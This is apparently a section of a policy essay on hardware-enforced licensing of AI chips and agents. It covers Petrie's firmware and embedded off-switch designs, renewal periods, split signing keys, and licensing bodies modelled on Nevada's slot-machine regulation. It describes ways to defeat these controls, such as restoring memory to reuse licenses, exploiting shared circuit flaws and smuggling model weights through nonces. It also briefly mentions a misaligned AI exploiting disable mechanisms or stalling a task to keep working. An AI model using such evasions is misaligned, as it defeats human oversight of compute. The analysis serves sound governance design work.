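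Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed an offline license simple enough to add to existing accelerators with a firmware update. The license holds three values: the chip's ID, the license's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. The license goes through these steps:

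1. The owner sends the chip's ID to the regulator, through a website or even by email, with any details the regulator wants, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a license for that chip. The chip's maker can deliver the file but doesn't decide who gets one.
3. When the chip starts, or has used up its last allowance, it looks for a license with the right chip ID, a sensible allowance, a valid signature, and a number higher than any it has used before.
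4. If it finds one, it permanently records the license's number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it returns an error message and refuses to compute.

The chip needs no connection while it runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes this a general rule for licensed agents: a slow online process issues the license, a fast local one enforces it, and no single action should depend on reaching the licensing body.

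The weakest point is the record in step 4. If the owner could erase it, one license would run the chip forever. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could copy the memory before using a license and put the copy back afterwards. Petrie therefore suggests recording the number in tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can restore. An existing accelerator may have only tens or hundreds to spare. The unused allowance disappears when the power goes off, so every restart uses up a license. A chip with 100 spare fuses that restarts once a week would run out of them in less than two years.

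The chip's maker also keeps a lot of power in this design, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. Anyone with the maker's signing key can sign a version that accepts licenses from someone else or runs without one.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a fairly robust version of hardware-enforced licensing would take about six months to develop, and thought Nvidia's H100 probably already had the necessary security features. Two years later, Ansari still listed it among the mechanisms that need research and development. It may still need this work because no law requires it, rather than because the engineering is hard.

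### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check from the firmware into the circuits. Thousands of security blocks sit among the accelerator's ordinary circuits, and each controls a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Each block works like this:

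1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip passes this on to the licensing body.
3. If the body approves, it signs the nonce and returns the signature as the license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
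5. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops again.

An old license is useless because it was issued for an old nonce. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block used two licenses a day for five years, they would use 3.65 trillion licenses in total. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched any of the old ones would then be about 1 in 10²⁶. The main version of the block also stores no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it under a microscope.

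However, the nonces have to leave the building. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes of data per request and acknowledges that secure data centers may object. At one request a day per chip, 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte of random-looking numbers daily. If someone had rigged the blocks, those numbers could be used to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three years.

The point of having so many blocks is that the attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and the attacker defeats each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fall is

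0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Someone who tried this on 10,000 chips would probably not free a single one.

That result assumes that one working block is enough to make the chip useless. The paper's introduction says that an attacker must get around every block, but its description of the design says a majority. If getting around 501 blocks were enough, the same attacker would succeed practically every time. Neural networks can often tolerate some faulty arithmetic, so designers would need to test how many working blocks it takes to ruin the chip's output.

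The other assumption is independence. If every block is a copy of one design, a mistake in the signature circuit is in all of them. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker finds such a shared flaw. The chance that all the blocks fall is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

For *q* = 0.01 this comes to about 0.01, more than 200 times the earlier figure, and it would stay there even with a million blocks. The flaw would also affect every chip of that design. ROCA, described in the previous section, was a real flaw of this kind.

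The paper's remedy is to mix several block designs on each chip. If designers divided the 1,000 blocks equally among three unrelated designs, each with its own 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all the blocks are compromised would drop to about 0.00009. One of the suggested designs uses no cryptography. The block and the licensing body share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must reveal 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

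Even with mixed designs, a sudden drop in voltage reaches every block at once, so the paper suggests that the blocks run their checks at random moments. A stolen signing key also opens every block that accepts it, and the licensing body can't replace a public key that is part of the wiring. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage.

### How long a license should last

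Withdrawing a license usually means refusing to renew it, so the license period determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. With 90-day licenses, it takes 45 days on average and 90 at worst, because the decision can come at any point in the period. Shorter licenses make withdrawal faster, but an outage at the licensing body then stops more chips. The table assumes a three-day outage and 100,000 chips that renew at the last moment, with renewal dates spread evenly.

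| License period | Average wait for withdrawal | Longest wait | Renewals a year | Chips the outage stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 36.5 million | 100,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 5.2 million | About 43,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.2 million | 10,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | About 406,000 | About 3,300 |

Renewing early makes outages much less harmful. If chips with 90-day licenses renew every 60 days, an outage of up to 30 days stops none of them. But the average wait for a withdrawal to take effect rises from 45 days to 60, because every chip has at least 30 days left on its license.

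Some industrial software already works this way. According to Inductive Automation's *leased licensing*, the company's software tries to renew its license every hour. If it can't reach the server, it keeps running until a longer timeout expires, so an owner who disconnects the network on purpose can use the software for that long without renewing the license.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licenses that last for days. Petrie and Aarne use three months as an example, and note that frequent renewals burden operators. For data centers that are cut off from the internet, they suggest bringing licenses in through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. This wouldn't work with the embedded blocks, which have to send their nonces out. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes the extreme case, in which each license covers so little computing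 that renewal is almost continuous. The licensing body could then stop a model very quickly, but a fault in its servers could also stop the model very quickly.

All these waits are longer if owners can save up licenses. An owner with four spare 90-day licenses, besides the one in use, could keep a chip running for up to 450 days after a withdrawal. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. Counting clock cycles leaves another loophole, because an owner can leave the chip idle and save its allowance for later. A secure clock would close this loophole, but it needs power even when the chip is off.

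For the purchasing agent's data center, a 14-day license that the chips renew every day seems a reasonable compromise. A withdrawal would take about two weeks to take effect, and an outage would have to last nearly that long to stop the chips.

### When the care robot's license lapses

In Petrie's designs, a chip without a license stops. Ansari describes a gentler scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which an accelerator without a license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. A fleet of 10,000 unlicensed accelerators would do the work of 100 licensed ones, enough to run a few small services but far too little for a large training run. Ma and Forzani also consider a complete shutdown too drastic, because it disrupts other work on the same system.

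Neither response is safe for the care robot. Halting is dangerous in the middle of a lift, and a gate at 1 percent speed would react to the man a hundred times too slowly. Someone might also cause a lapse on purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that attackers, or even a misaligned AI system, could exploit a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, and that this could endanger people. The robot should therefore handle a lapse safely whatever the cause:

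1. With 30 days left, the gate starts asking for a new license every day. If it still has none with 14 days left, the robot warns the family and the maker phones them.
2. Before each task, the gate checks that the license will outlast it. With less than an hour left, it refuses to start a lift.
3. If the license lapses during a lift anyway, perhaps because someone has corrected a wrong clock, the gate lets the planner finish. The limits on force and speed still apply.
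4. Once the man is safely down, the gate refuses further lifts but still lets the robot move out of the way and call for help.

After a tamper alarm, the gate should stop accepting the planner's commands at once. A lapsed license is different because it is no evidence that anything is wrong with the planner, which was allowed to lift the man a minute earlier. Step 3 still needs a time limit, such as ten minutes, after which the fallback controller puts the man down. Otherwise the planner could keep working indefinitely by never finishing the lift.

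The robot's gate should also store its expiry date in protected memory. If its allowance started at zero after every restart, as it does in the embedded blocks, a power cut at night could leave the man stuck in bed in the morning. Deliberately withdrawing the license would also leave him stuck, so someone has to arrange a human carer first. If the flaw affects only one task, the licensing body could issue a narrower license that permits the others.

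The purchasing agent is much simpler. When its license lapses, the gate stops signing payments, and an employee finishes the open orders.

### Splitting the signing key

Whoever can sign licenses controls every chip that accepts them. To avoid giving one office that power, the chips can require signatures from *k* of *n* key holders, as the guarantee processor does for updates. The chip must count each holder only once, or one holder could sign *k* times. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a license by refusing to sign, because only *k* − 1 would be left to sign it. The next section discusses who the holders should be.

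Any four holders can authorize or block a license under a 4-of-7 rule, while a 5-of-7 rule requires five to authorize one but lets any three block it. The last column of the table shows the probability that enough holders could sign on a given day if each were available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Needed to authorize | Needed to block | Enough holders available |
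|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 | Almost 100% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 48% |

A high threshold makes sense for permitting something new but is riskier for renewals, because blocking a renewal turns chips off. Petrie's example of two-thirds of regulators would mean five of the seven key holders here, so any three could shut down every chip in the scheme by blocking renewals. If three holders lost their keys for good, the chips would stop permanently, so the keys need secure backups in several places.

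*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a license from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. But one careless or bribed key holder could then keep a dangerous chip running, and a thief would need only one key. Requiring four of seven key holders to approve renewals, and five of seven to approve new permissions, would probably be a better balance.

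Shared keys could also control the start of a large training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests this for extreme cases only. Accelerators would not begin a risky run until several parties, possibly including regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had signed the workload. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the proposal, calls this distributing a "start switch". The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that more than one authorized person has to open.

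The rule would stop a single reckless developer from starting a dangerous run, but it would give everyone with a veto great power. The proposal itself notes that well-meant vetoes have often blocked useful projects. The signers would also need details of the run that the developer wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might reduce that problem.

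Ansari found no prototype of such a system, and lists signers who don't respond as an unsolved problem. If silence counts as consent, a developer can send a small office more requests than it can answer and wait, but if it counts as refusal, every absent official has a veto. Signers who consent before training can also judge only a plan, because there is no trained model to test. Signing for a month at a time, after tests of the partly trained model, would give them more evidence.

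These ideas have some support among people who design treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four included an authority's approval before training, four included kill switches, and three included offline licenses in firmware.

### Changing the rules, and changing them back

Licenses can also make owners install updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware can't use the license until its owner updates the firmware. Otherwise, an owner who disliked a new rule could avoid it by not installing the update.

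An update to the care robot should need two signatures: one from the maker, to show that the firmware is genuine, and one from the licensing body, to show that examiners approved it. Neither the maker nor the licensing body could then change the rules alone, which fixes the weakness in Petrie's firmware design.

Agreement is harder when the signers are states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which every approving state must sign each new set of rules, which expires after, for example, three months. If the states can't agree on a new set, a majority can extend the current one, so a single state can't turn off everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But if only a few signatures were enough for an extension, some states could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centers. Keeping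 each state's signing key in a sealed device that can't sign two conflicting versions might prevent this, though nobody has worked out the details.

The chip also has to reject old firmware, because a signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the version it covers. The usual protection is a minimum version number stored in fuses, which can only go up. The chip will not start any firmware below that number. Petrie points out that raising the number may be a separate step from installing the update, so the regulator should ask for an attestation that the owner has done both.

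This protection also prevents anyone from undoing a bad update by reinstalling the previous version. If version 7 works well, version 8 makes the robot drop things, and the minimum is already 8, the maker has to release version 7's code again as version 9, with new signatures. It is easier to leave the minimum at 7 for the first two weeks so that owners can switch back. For an urgent security fix, the minimum should go up immediately, because a delay would leave the old flaw open to attack.

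Trying the update on a few robots first can easily miss a rare fault. If the maker updates 1,000 of its 100,000 robots and each does four lifts a day, a two-week trial covers 56,000 lifts. If the new version drops someone once in 100,000 lifts, there is a 57 percent chance that no one is dropped during the trial. The full fleet would then drop about four people a day. A small trial is still worth doing, but it can't replace the joint tests in the previous section.

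An update could also break the program that installs updates, so the chip needs a small recovery program in permanent memory that can check and install signed firmware. Nobody can repair a flaw in the recovery program later. Petrie and Aarne see the same drawback in any fallback version that updates can't revoke.

Some researchers want permanent limits on the rules. In Dalrymple's original plan for flexHEG, the rules would have restricted all future rules, so that no update could remove users' protections. Petrie and colleagues judged key parts of that plan infeasible for now. A broad guarantee, such as that no future rule may favor one country over another, is also hard to state precisely. A narrower one is easier to write. For example, the care robot's fallback controller could keep its few safe moves in permanent memory, so that no update could stop the robot from putting the man down.

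## Who should run the licensing body, and what limits its power

Permanent memory can protect only a few narrow things, such as the care robot's safe moves. For everything else, owners depend on the people who write the rules, test the chips and hold the signing keys. Most proposals call for these people to be independent, but independence means little until someone defines it as a set of conditions that an outsider can check.

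| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the heads, for how long, and on what grounds anyone can dismiss them |
| Funding | Whether the body or its laboratories earn more by approving chips than by refusing them |
| Evidence | Whether examiners can get source code, design files and unlocked chips without the maker's consent |
| Publication | Whether examiners can publish a bad result without permission |
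| Appeal | Whether people who did not make a decision can reverse it, and who may ask them to |
| Separation | Whether different people write the rules, test the chips and hold the keys |

An outsider can check most of these limits in a statute, a budget or a contract. Funding is easy to get wrong. If a laboratory earns $200,000 per chip and one maker sends it ten chips a year, failing one chip could lose it $2 million a year, because the maker could switch to another laboratory. The licensing body could avoid this by collecting the fees itself and assigning laboratories by lottery.

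Publication should be delayed for a short, fixed period, such as 90 days, so that the maker can repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Without a fixed end, the maker could extend the delay forever. People other than the makers, such as the frail man's family, should also be able to appeal, because makers will challenge refusals but have no reason to challenge approvals.

### How Nevada licenses gambling machines

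Nevada's licensing of slot machines is probably the closest working example of such a body. A slot machine is a locked computer whose owner might profit from breaking the rules, and the player can't inspect it. The state's Gaming Control Board tests machines and investigates companies, while a separate Gaming Commission makes the regulations and hears appeals. The governor appoints the members of both.

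The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) sets out how a new machine gets approval:

1. The manufacturer gets a license for itself, since only a licensed manufacturer can apply.
2. It chooses a registered private laboratory and agrees on a fee. The laboratory has to use test methods that the Board has approved.
3. The laboratory certifies under penalty of perjury that the machine meets the rules. It also confirms that the source code it read produces materially the same software as the production version, and lists a hash of each relevant file.
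4. The Board can demand up to two working machines, take them apart and destroy components, at the manufacturer's expense.
5. The Board's Chair can require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino. The manufacturer may not change the machine during the trial without permission, and neither its staff nor the casino's may play it.
6. The Board's laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works, without recommending approval or refusal. The manufacturer corrects any mistakes and certifies the explanation under penalty of perjury.
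7. The Chair approves or refuses the machine, or passes the decision to the full Board and the Commission.

The sworn explanation in step 6 would be worth copying. If the machine later behaves differently from the explanation, the Chair can revoke its approval without proving that anyone meant to cheat. ROCA got through because certifiers never received the source code, and step 3 closes that gap.

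The standard hash, SHA-1, is weak. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could prepare such a pair, submit the harmless file and install the other. The Chair can accept a different method, but a body for AI chips should require a stronger hash from the start.

After approval, each machine has a permanent serial number on its frame, and the manufacturer records who received it. Casinos may not alter how a machine works and must list any repairs to parts that affect the result. Board agents also check machines in the casinos. Some state regulators put tamper-evident tape over the memory that holds the program. The tape can reveal that someone swapped the program and then put the original back, which a code check would miss, but the code check is still needed to catch a program that was bad when it arrived.

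If the Chair revokes a slot machine's approval, the manufacturer has 20 days to ask the full Board for a review. It can then go to the Commission and finally to the courts, but the revocation stays in force throughout. A wrong decision about a slot machine costs money, but wrongly shutting down a care robot could leave someone unable to get out of bed. The appeal should therefore come before the shutdown unless the danger is immediate.

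Nevada's rules give the Board good access to evidence. It has immediate access to the laboratories' premises, and each manufacturer must employ someone who can answer technical questions. The funding arrangement is weaker, because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories. To limit this conflict of interest, laboratories may not own a stake in any manufacturer or help design its machines, and they must report attempts to influence them. A tester who recently worked for a manufacturer must wait a year after joining the laboratory before examining any product they worked on for that manufacturer.

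These safeguards matter more as the state does less of its own testing. The testing company BMM describes a plan to turn some state employees into auditors of the private laboratories. According to Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*, the Board has since July 2024 relied on the laboratories' results as much as it can.

The system is also weak on publication and separation of powers. Laboratories must keep their findings confidential, and the Chair may publish a list of revoked machines but doesn't have to. The Chair issues the technical standards, rules on applications and revokes approvals. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *NGC Reg. 14 GCB Recommended Draft* (2025) cites a 2025 state law that allows administrative approval of new machines. This is faster, but one official can now approve a machine without the Commission reviewing the decision.

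### The regulator's employee who rigged the machines

Ronald Harris worked for years in the Board's electronics division. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that he secretly wrote a program for the laptops that agents used to check slot machines. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code that made the machine pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a certain sequence.

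By late 1994 Harris could also predict the results of some electronic games without touching them. He and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. They then tried for $100,000 in Atlantic City, using source code that the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’* describes as highly confidential. The authorities arrested McNeal before the casino paid, and arrested Harris when he landed in Las Vegas.

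Harris pleaded guilty to slot cheating, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, mostly through tax forms, and said nobody knew the real total. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who ran the Board's laboratory, with uncovering the slot scheme.

The laptops were dangerous because they could change a machine as well as read it. An inspector's tool for AI chips should only be able to request an attestation, and the chip should not accept code through that connection. Someone outside the inspectors' department should also check the tool's software before each round of visits.

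The keno scheme is harder to prevent, because Harris needed only knowledge. An examiner who finds a flaw in the care robot's gate could likewise keep quiet and sell it. Giving each examiner only part of the code would reduce that risk but make flaws harder to find. It seems better to have a second laboratory examine the same code, so that an examiner who hides a flaw risks someone else reporting it.

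Routine statistical checks would probably not have exposed the rigged slot machines. Suppose a machine takes a million $1 bets, and the payout on each bet has a standard deviation of $10. Chance alone moves the average payout by about 10/√1,000,000, or one cent per bet. One rigged jackpot of $10,000 moves it by the same amount. Harris and McNeal were caught after trying to win a very large prize in public. An examiner who sold a hostile state a way past the purchasing agent's payment limit would leave no such public evidence.

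### What carries over to AI chips

Much of Nevada's procedure would suit the care robot's gate, which also runs a small, fixed program. The manufacturer's license, the sworn explanation, the check that source code matches the product, and the trial outside the laboratory could apply with few changes.

The trial in a casino works partly because the casino could lose its own license. A family has no license and no security cameras, so in a private house more depends on the seal. A data center is much more like a casino, because the state could license its operator, send inspectors without warning and close it for cheating.

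Nevada's system for licensing slot machines fits the planner and the purchasing agent badly. A slot machine's program doesn't change unless someone modifies it, and its payout rate can be calculated in advance. An agent's developer may replace the underlying AI model every few months, and nobody can calculate how often the agent will mislead a supplier. Under Nevada's rules, approval also doesn't certify that a machine is safe, which is the main thing the care robot's license has to cover.

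### Who would choose the values

Nevada's rules for gambling machines express some values as numbers and leave others to judgment. For fairness to players, the rules require every bet to have a theoretical payout of at least 75 percent, which an examiner can verify from the program. They also ban themes that are obscene or that portray people offensively because of race or religion, and an official has to look at the machine to decide whether its theme is allowed.

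Ordinary players have little say in the technical standards. Anyone interested has 30 days to comment on a proposed standard, but only licensed manufacturers and the larger licensed gambling businesses can file a formal objection with the Commission. If a body for AI chips copied this arrangement, the robot's maker could formally object to a force limit, but people the robot might injure could only comment on it.

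Tao would limit agents by existing law and ethics. Tao argues that the people who make and enforce the laws should mostly not be close to AI development, to avoid conflicts of interest, though they would need developers' technical advice. Because Tao treats ethical norms as voluntary, developers would choose which ones to build in, guided by feedback from the market.

In the care robot's case, that feedback could be misleading. The buyer may be the man's son, who wants his father kept safely indoors, and the man himself may never choose a robot or write a review. A rule about confining people therefore belongs with legislatures and courts, which already deal with restraint in care homes. Engineers and doctors can set the force limit, and the man can decide when the robot wakes him.

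A chip sold in many countries could combine these decisions in layers. Let *C* mean that an action passes a core set of rules that applies everywhere, *N* that it passes the national rules and *H* that it passes the household's settings. The chip permits the action only if

*C* and *N* and *H*

Each layer can then add prohibitions but can't permit what another layer forbids. If the core limit is 60 newtons, a cautious country can lower it to 40, but nobody can raise it to 80. This doesn't work for duties to act. If one country requires carers to report suspected abuse and another forbids recording people at home, the maker needs different software for each country, and examiners have to test both versions.

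The formula also lets a government forbid too much, such as by stopping the robot from helping the man contact a banned political party. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a partial remedy for accelerators, a baseline set of rules that would always permit some computing, such as work on small clusters. They compare these rules to a bill of rights and expect them to be very difficult to implement at first.

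The robot could have a simpler version. Let *P* mean that the action is on a short protected list, which might include calling for help and phoning a friend. The formula becomes

*C* and (*P* or (*N* and *H*))

A government that objected to a protected action would have to ban the robot, which people would notice. States would probably argue for years about which actions belong on the protected list. A few might refuse any list, and the maker would have to decide whether to sell in those states.

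Countries could still share much of the testing. Lee Amaitis, a casino-technology executive, told Nevada legislators that laboratories could take programs approved by Nevada to other places that respected its standards, according to BMM. Similarly, many countries could rely on one examination of the gate's circuits and core rules, and each would then test only its own national file.

### A national agency, a group of states or an industry standard

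Making the licensing body a national agency is the quickest way to give it legal powers. Russell asked the US Senate for one in 2023, arguing that AI changes too fast for Congress to regulate it one bill at a time. An agency could make detailed rules itself, bring expertise into government and represent the country abroad.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives a more detailed plan, which covers models and data centers rather than chip designs. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Data centers would need their own license if they could do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes only about 100 H100 accelerators. A data center of that size would take about three years at full speed to reach the training threshold, so the regulator would know about operators long before they could reach it. Companies building on a licensed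 model would need a third kind of license, which would be approved automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

Under this plan, a safety board would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns, which fails the separation test. The plan doesn't mention a right of appeal. Any national agency would also be a problem for foreign buyers, because another country's government could turn off their chips.

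An international group of states would reassure those buyers more. If every approving state has to sign each new rule, no state can impose one on the others. But the state most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules can be. If four states want a force limit of 40 newtons and a fifth insists on 60, they can agree only on 60. The other four can still set 40 for the robot in their national files, but a lax shared rule on dangerous training runs is a serious problem because a run could harm people outside the country that allowed it.

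Majority voting would avoid that veto, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block new rules. Smaller states might share a seat.

Rival blocs would also have to trust the hardware. One option is an open design whose developers justify each choice to all sides. Another is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if they disagree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let someone break the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors.

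States might also leave. In a simplified version of Aarne and Petrie's model, a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, and the race has a chance *c* of ending in catastrophe, breaking it is worth

(1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5

This is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11 percent. They estimate that a perceived risk of around 10 percent could be enough to hold an agreement together. The result depends heavily on how high governments believe the risk is, and a government that puts it at 2 percent would do better to leave.

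An industry standard would be faster to write and could apply across borders without a treaty. Card companies already run one for the devices that read customers' PINs, and they have good reason to make it work because fraud costs their industry money. The maker of a care robot has a weaker reason, since the person being cared for would suffer any injury and the maker might only have to pay compensation later. Tao doubts that developers' own safety work is neutral or authoritative enough to earn public trust.

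A national agency that applies an international technical standard is probably the best choice to license the care robot. Engineers from industry can help write the test for a loose sensor cable, but they shouldn't decide when the robot may close the door. An international group makes more sense for large accelerators, because one country's mistake can hurt the others.

### The power to switch off every agent

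The most serious objection to all of these bodies is that they would hold too much power. If every care robot and purchasing agent in a country needed a current license, whoever controlled renewals could stop them all within weeks, and whoever controlled updates could change what they do, perhaps without most owners noticing.

The licensing body would have a power that older regulators lack, because a chip carries out any order that has a valid signature. When Nevada's Chair revokes an approval, people in the casinos still have to turn the machines off, and they can protest, delay or refuse an order that is plainly illegal. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military consisted largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country.

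The body might also come to serve the companies it licenses. It needs experts, and most of them will have worked for chipmakers or hope to. The large makers may even welcome expensive tests, because these burden small competitors more. A $5 million examination adds $5 to the price of each robot for a company that sells a million, but $5,000 for a start-up that sells a thousand.

Governments could misuse the body more directly. If an agency starts with limits on force, a government might later make it add a rule against helping protesters. Critics of the Clipper chip worried similarly about who would control its keys. Thieves and foreign spies would also try to get in. Harris corrupted the inspection system for a fairly small amount of money, and control over millions of agents would attract people with far larger budgets.

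Russell prefers programs that carry their own proofs of safety, which would remove much of this power. A corrupt examiner couldn't reject a valid proof from a competitor or accept a bad one from a friend. But someone still has to write the specification that the proof must satisfy. If the specification allows payments only to listed suppliers, whoever controls the list can put a company out of business by leaving it off, even when the proof is valid.

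Russell doesn't expect proofs to replace regulators soon. In the same testimony, he calls for licensing AI providers and registering hardware, and notes that a US restaurant needs about ten permits to open. He objects specifically to authorities that would have to approve software before it could run.

Aarne and Petrie offer several other limits, the mildest of which is to let chips prove what they are doing but not block anything. States would check one another's proofs and retaliate against cheating by means other than the chips, so nobody would hold an off switch. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with built-in enforcement, where a state that secretly escaped the rules could veto any change and leave its rivals bound by them. Proof without blocking works for treaties between states, but it can't stop a robot from injuring someone.

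Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser over time but never stricter, so owners would have nothing to fear from an update. However, the licensing body couldn't add a restriction after discovering a new danger, or force owners to repair a flaw. A ratchet would suit a scheme that began with very strict rules, but hardly any maker would agree to start there.

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers are independent. Suppose an update needs signatures from five of seven key holders, and each holder has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least five are corrupt that year is about 1 in 480 million. If one government can dismiss five of the holders, that calculation no longer applies, and the risk depends on whether that government will abuse its power.

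Open designs let outsiders see what a chip can enforce, but outsiders also need to see each new rule. The chip could reject any update that hasn't been in a public log for two weeks, except for urgent repairs that expire quickly. The body could still issue a bad rule, but it couldn't keep the rule secret, and people would have time to challenge it in court.

Giving the body less to control would also help. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off personal devices, and the University of Cambridge summary recommends leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing. If the body can withdraw a license only from a whole design, it can't single out a critic's robot, but it also can't stop one stolen robot.

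These limits answer the objection fairly well for the care robot's gate, because a would-be dictator would gain little from the power to set force limits and reject faulty sensors. But they don't answer it for a body that could rewrite the rules of every agent in every data center. Until there is a better safeguard than a promise among governments, such a body should be able to refuse new chip designs and stop those with proven flaws, but not add new values to chips already in use.

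### What governments can already do

The US government already restricts who abroad may buy leading AI chips. Aarne and Petrie note that its definition of the restricted chips is imperfect but appears to have covered the relevant ones since an update in October 2023.

Export control does poorly at separating rule-writing from licensing and at allowing appeals. The Commerce Department does both jobs, and its decisions are difficult to appeal because US law exempts most of them from the usual court review of agency actions. A switch in the hardware would let a regulator use the same power more quickly, and it would be harder to resist.

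Promises by AI companies are weaker still. At the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, leading companies promised governments that they would restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. ControlAI points out that these promises are voluntary, so no regulator can enforce them.

The European Commission comes closer to passing the tests. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has a legal right to evidence and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. Elected legislators passed the law, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts. But the Commission also helps to fill in the details of the law it enforces, so rule-making and enforcement aren't fully separate.

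None of these arrangements licenses chips that enforce values. For example, the European Commission could restrict the model behind the purchasing agent, but under these powers it would not examine the chip that holds the agent's payment key or approve the rules stored there.

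## Keeping unlicensed agents and chips out of use

Even a perfect seal restrains only an agent that runs on the chip or acts through it. The company with the purchasing agent could move the work to an old accelerator, rent one in another country, or download a model that never had any rules. A licensing scheme therefore also has to make these alternatives harder to get or less useful.

### The chips already in use

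The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, and that this total was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached about 45 million by the end of November.

Suppose that from a certain day every new accelerator sold anywhere needs an operating license, and that nobody retires an old one. If total computing power doubles every *D* months, the licensed share after *t* months is

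1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*)

With *D* = 7, licensed chips make up half of the stock after seven months. The table adds two slower cases. In the last, the stock stops growing and owners replace a fifth of the old chips each year.

| Total computing power | Licensed chips reach half | Licensed chips reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 7 months | 23 months |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2 years | 6.6 years |
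| Stays level | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

These times assume that every maker takes part. If makers who refuse supply 30 percent of new computing power, licensed chips take about 13 months to reach half of the total even at the fastest growth rate, and they never pass 70 percent. These times are also counted from when licensed chips go on sale. At the recent pace, each year of delay more than triples the unlicensed stock.

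The number of chips left over matters more than their share of the total. One percent of 45 million H100s is 450,000 chips, which at 40 percent of full speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 630 megawatts, so inspectors could look for them in electricity records. Running an agent takes far fewer chips. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold a model with a trillion weights, and they draw about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

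A regulator can register large data centers and require their owners to install a firmware license like Petrie's on existing accelerators. This should work for companies that want to stay on good terms with the regulator. An owner who wants to avoid the rules will keep the old firmware, and the regulator will have to wait for the chips to wear out or become too expensive to run.

### Smuggled and foreign chips

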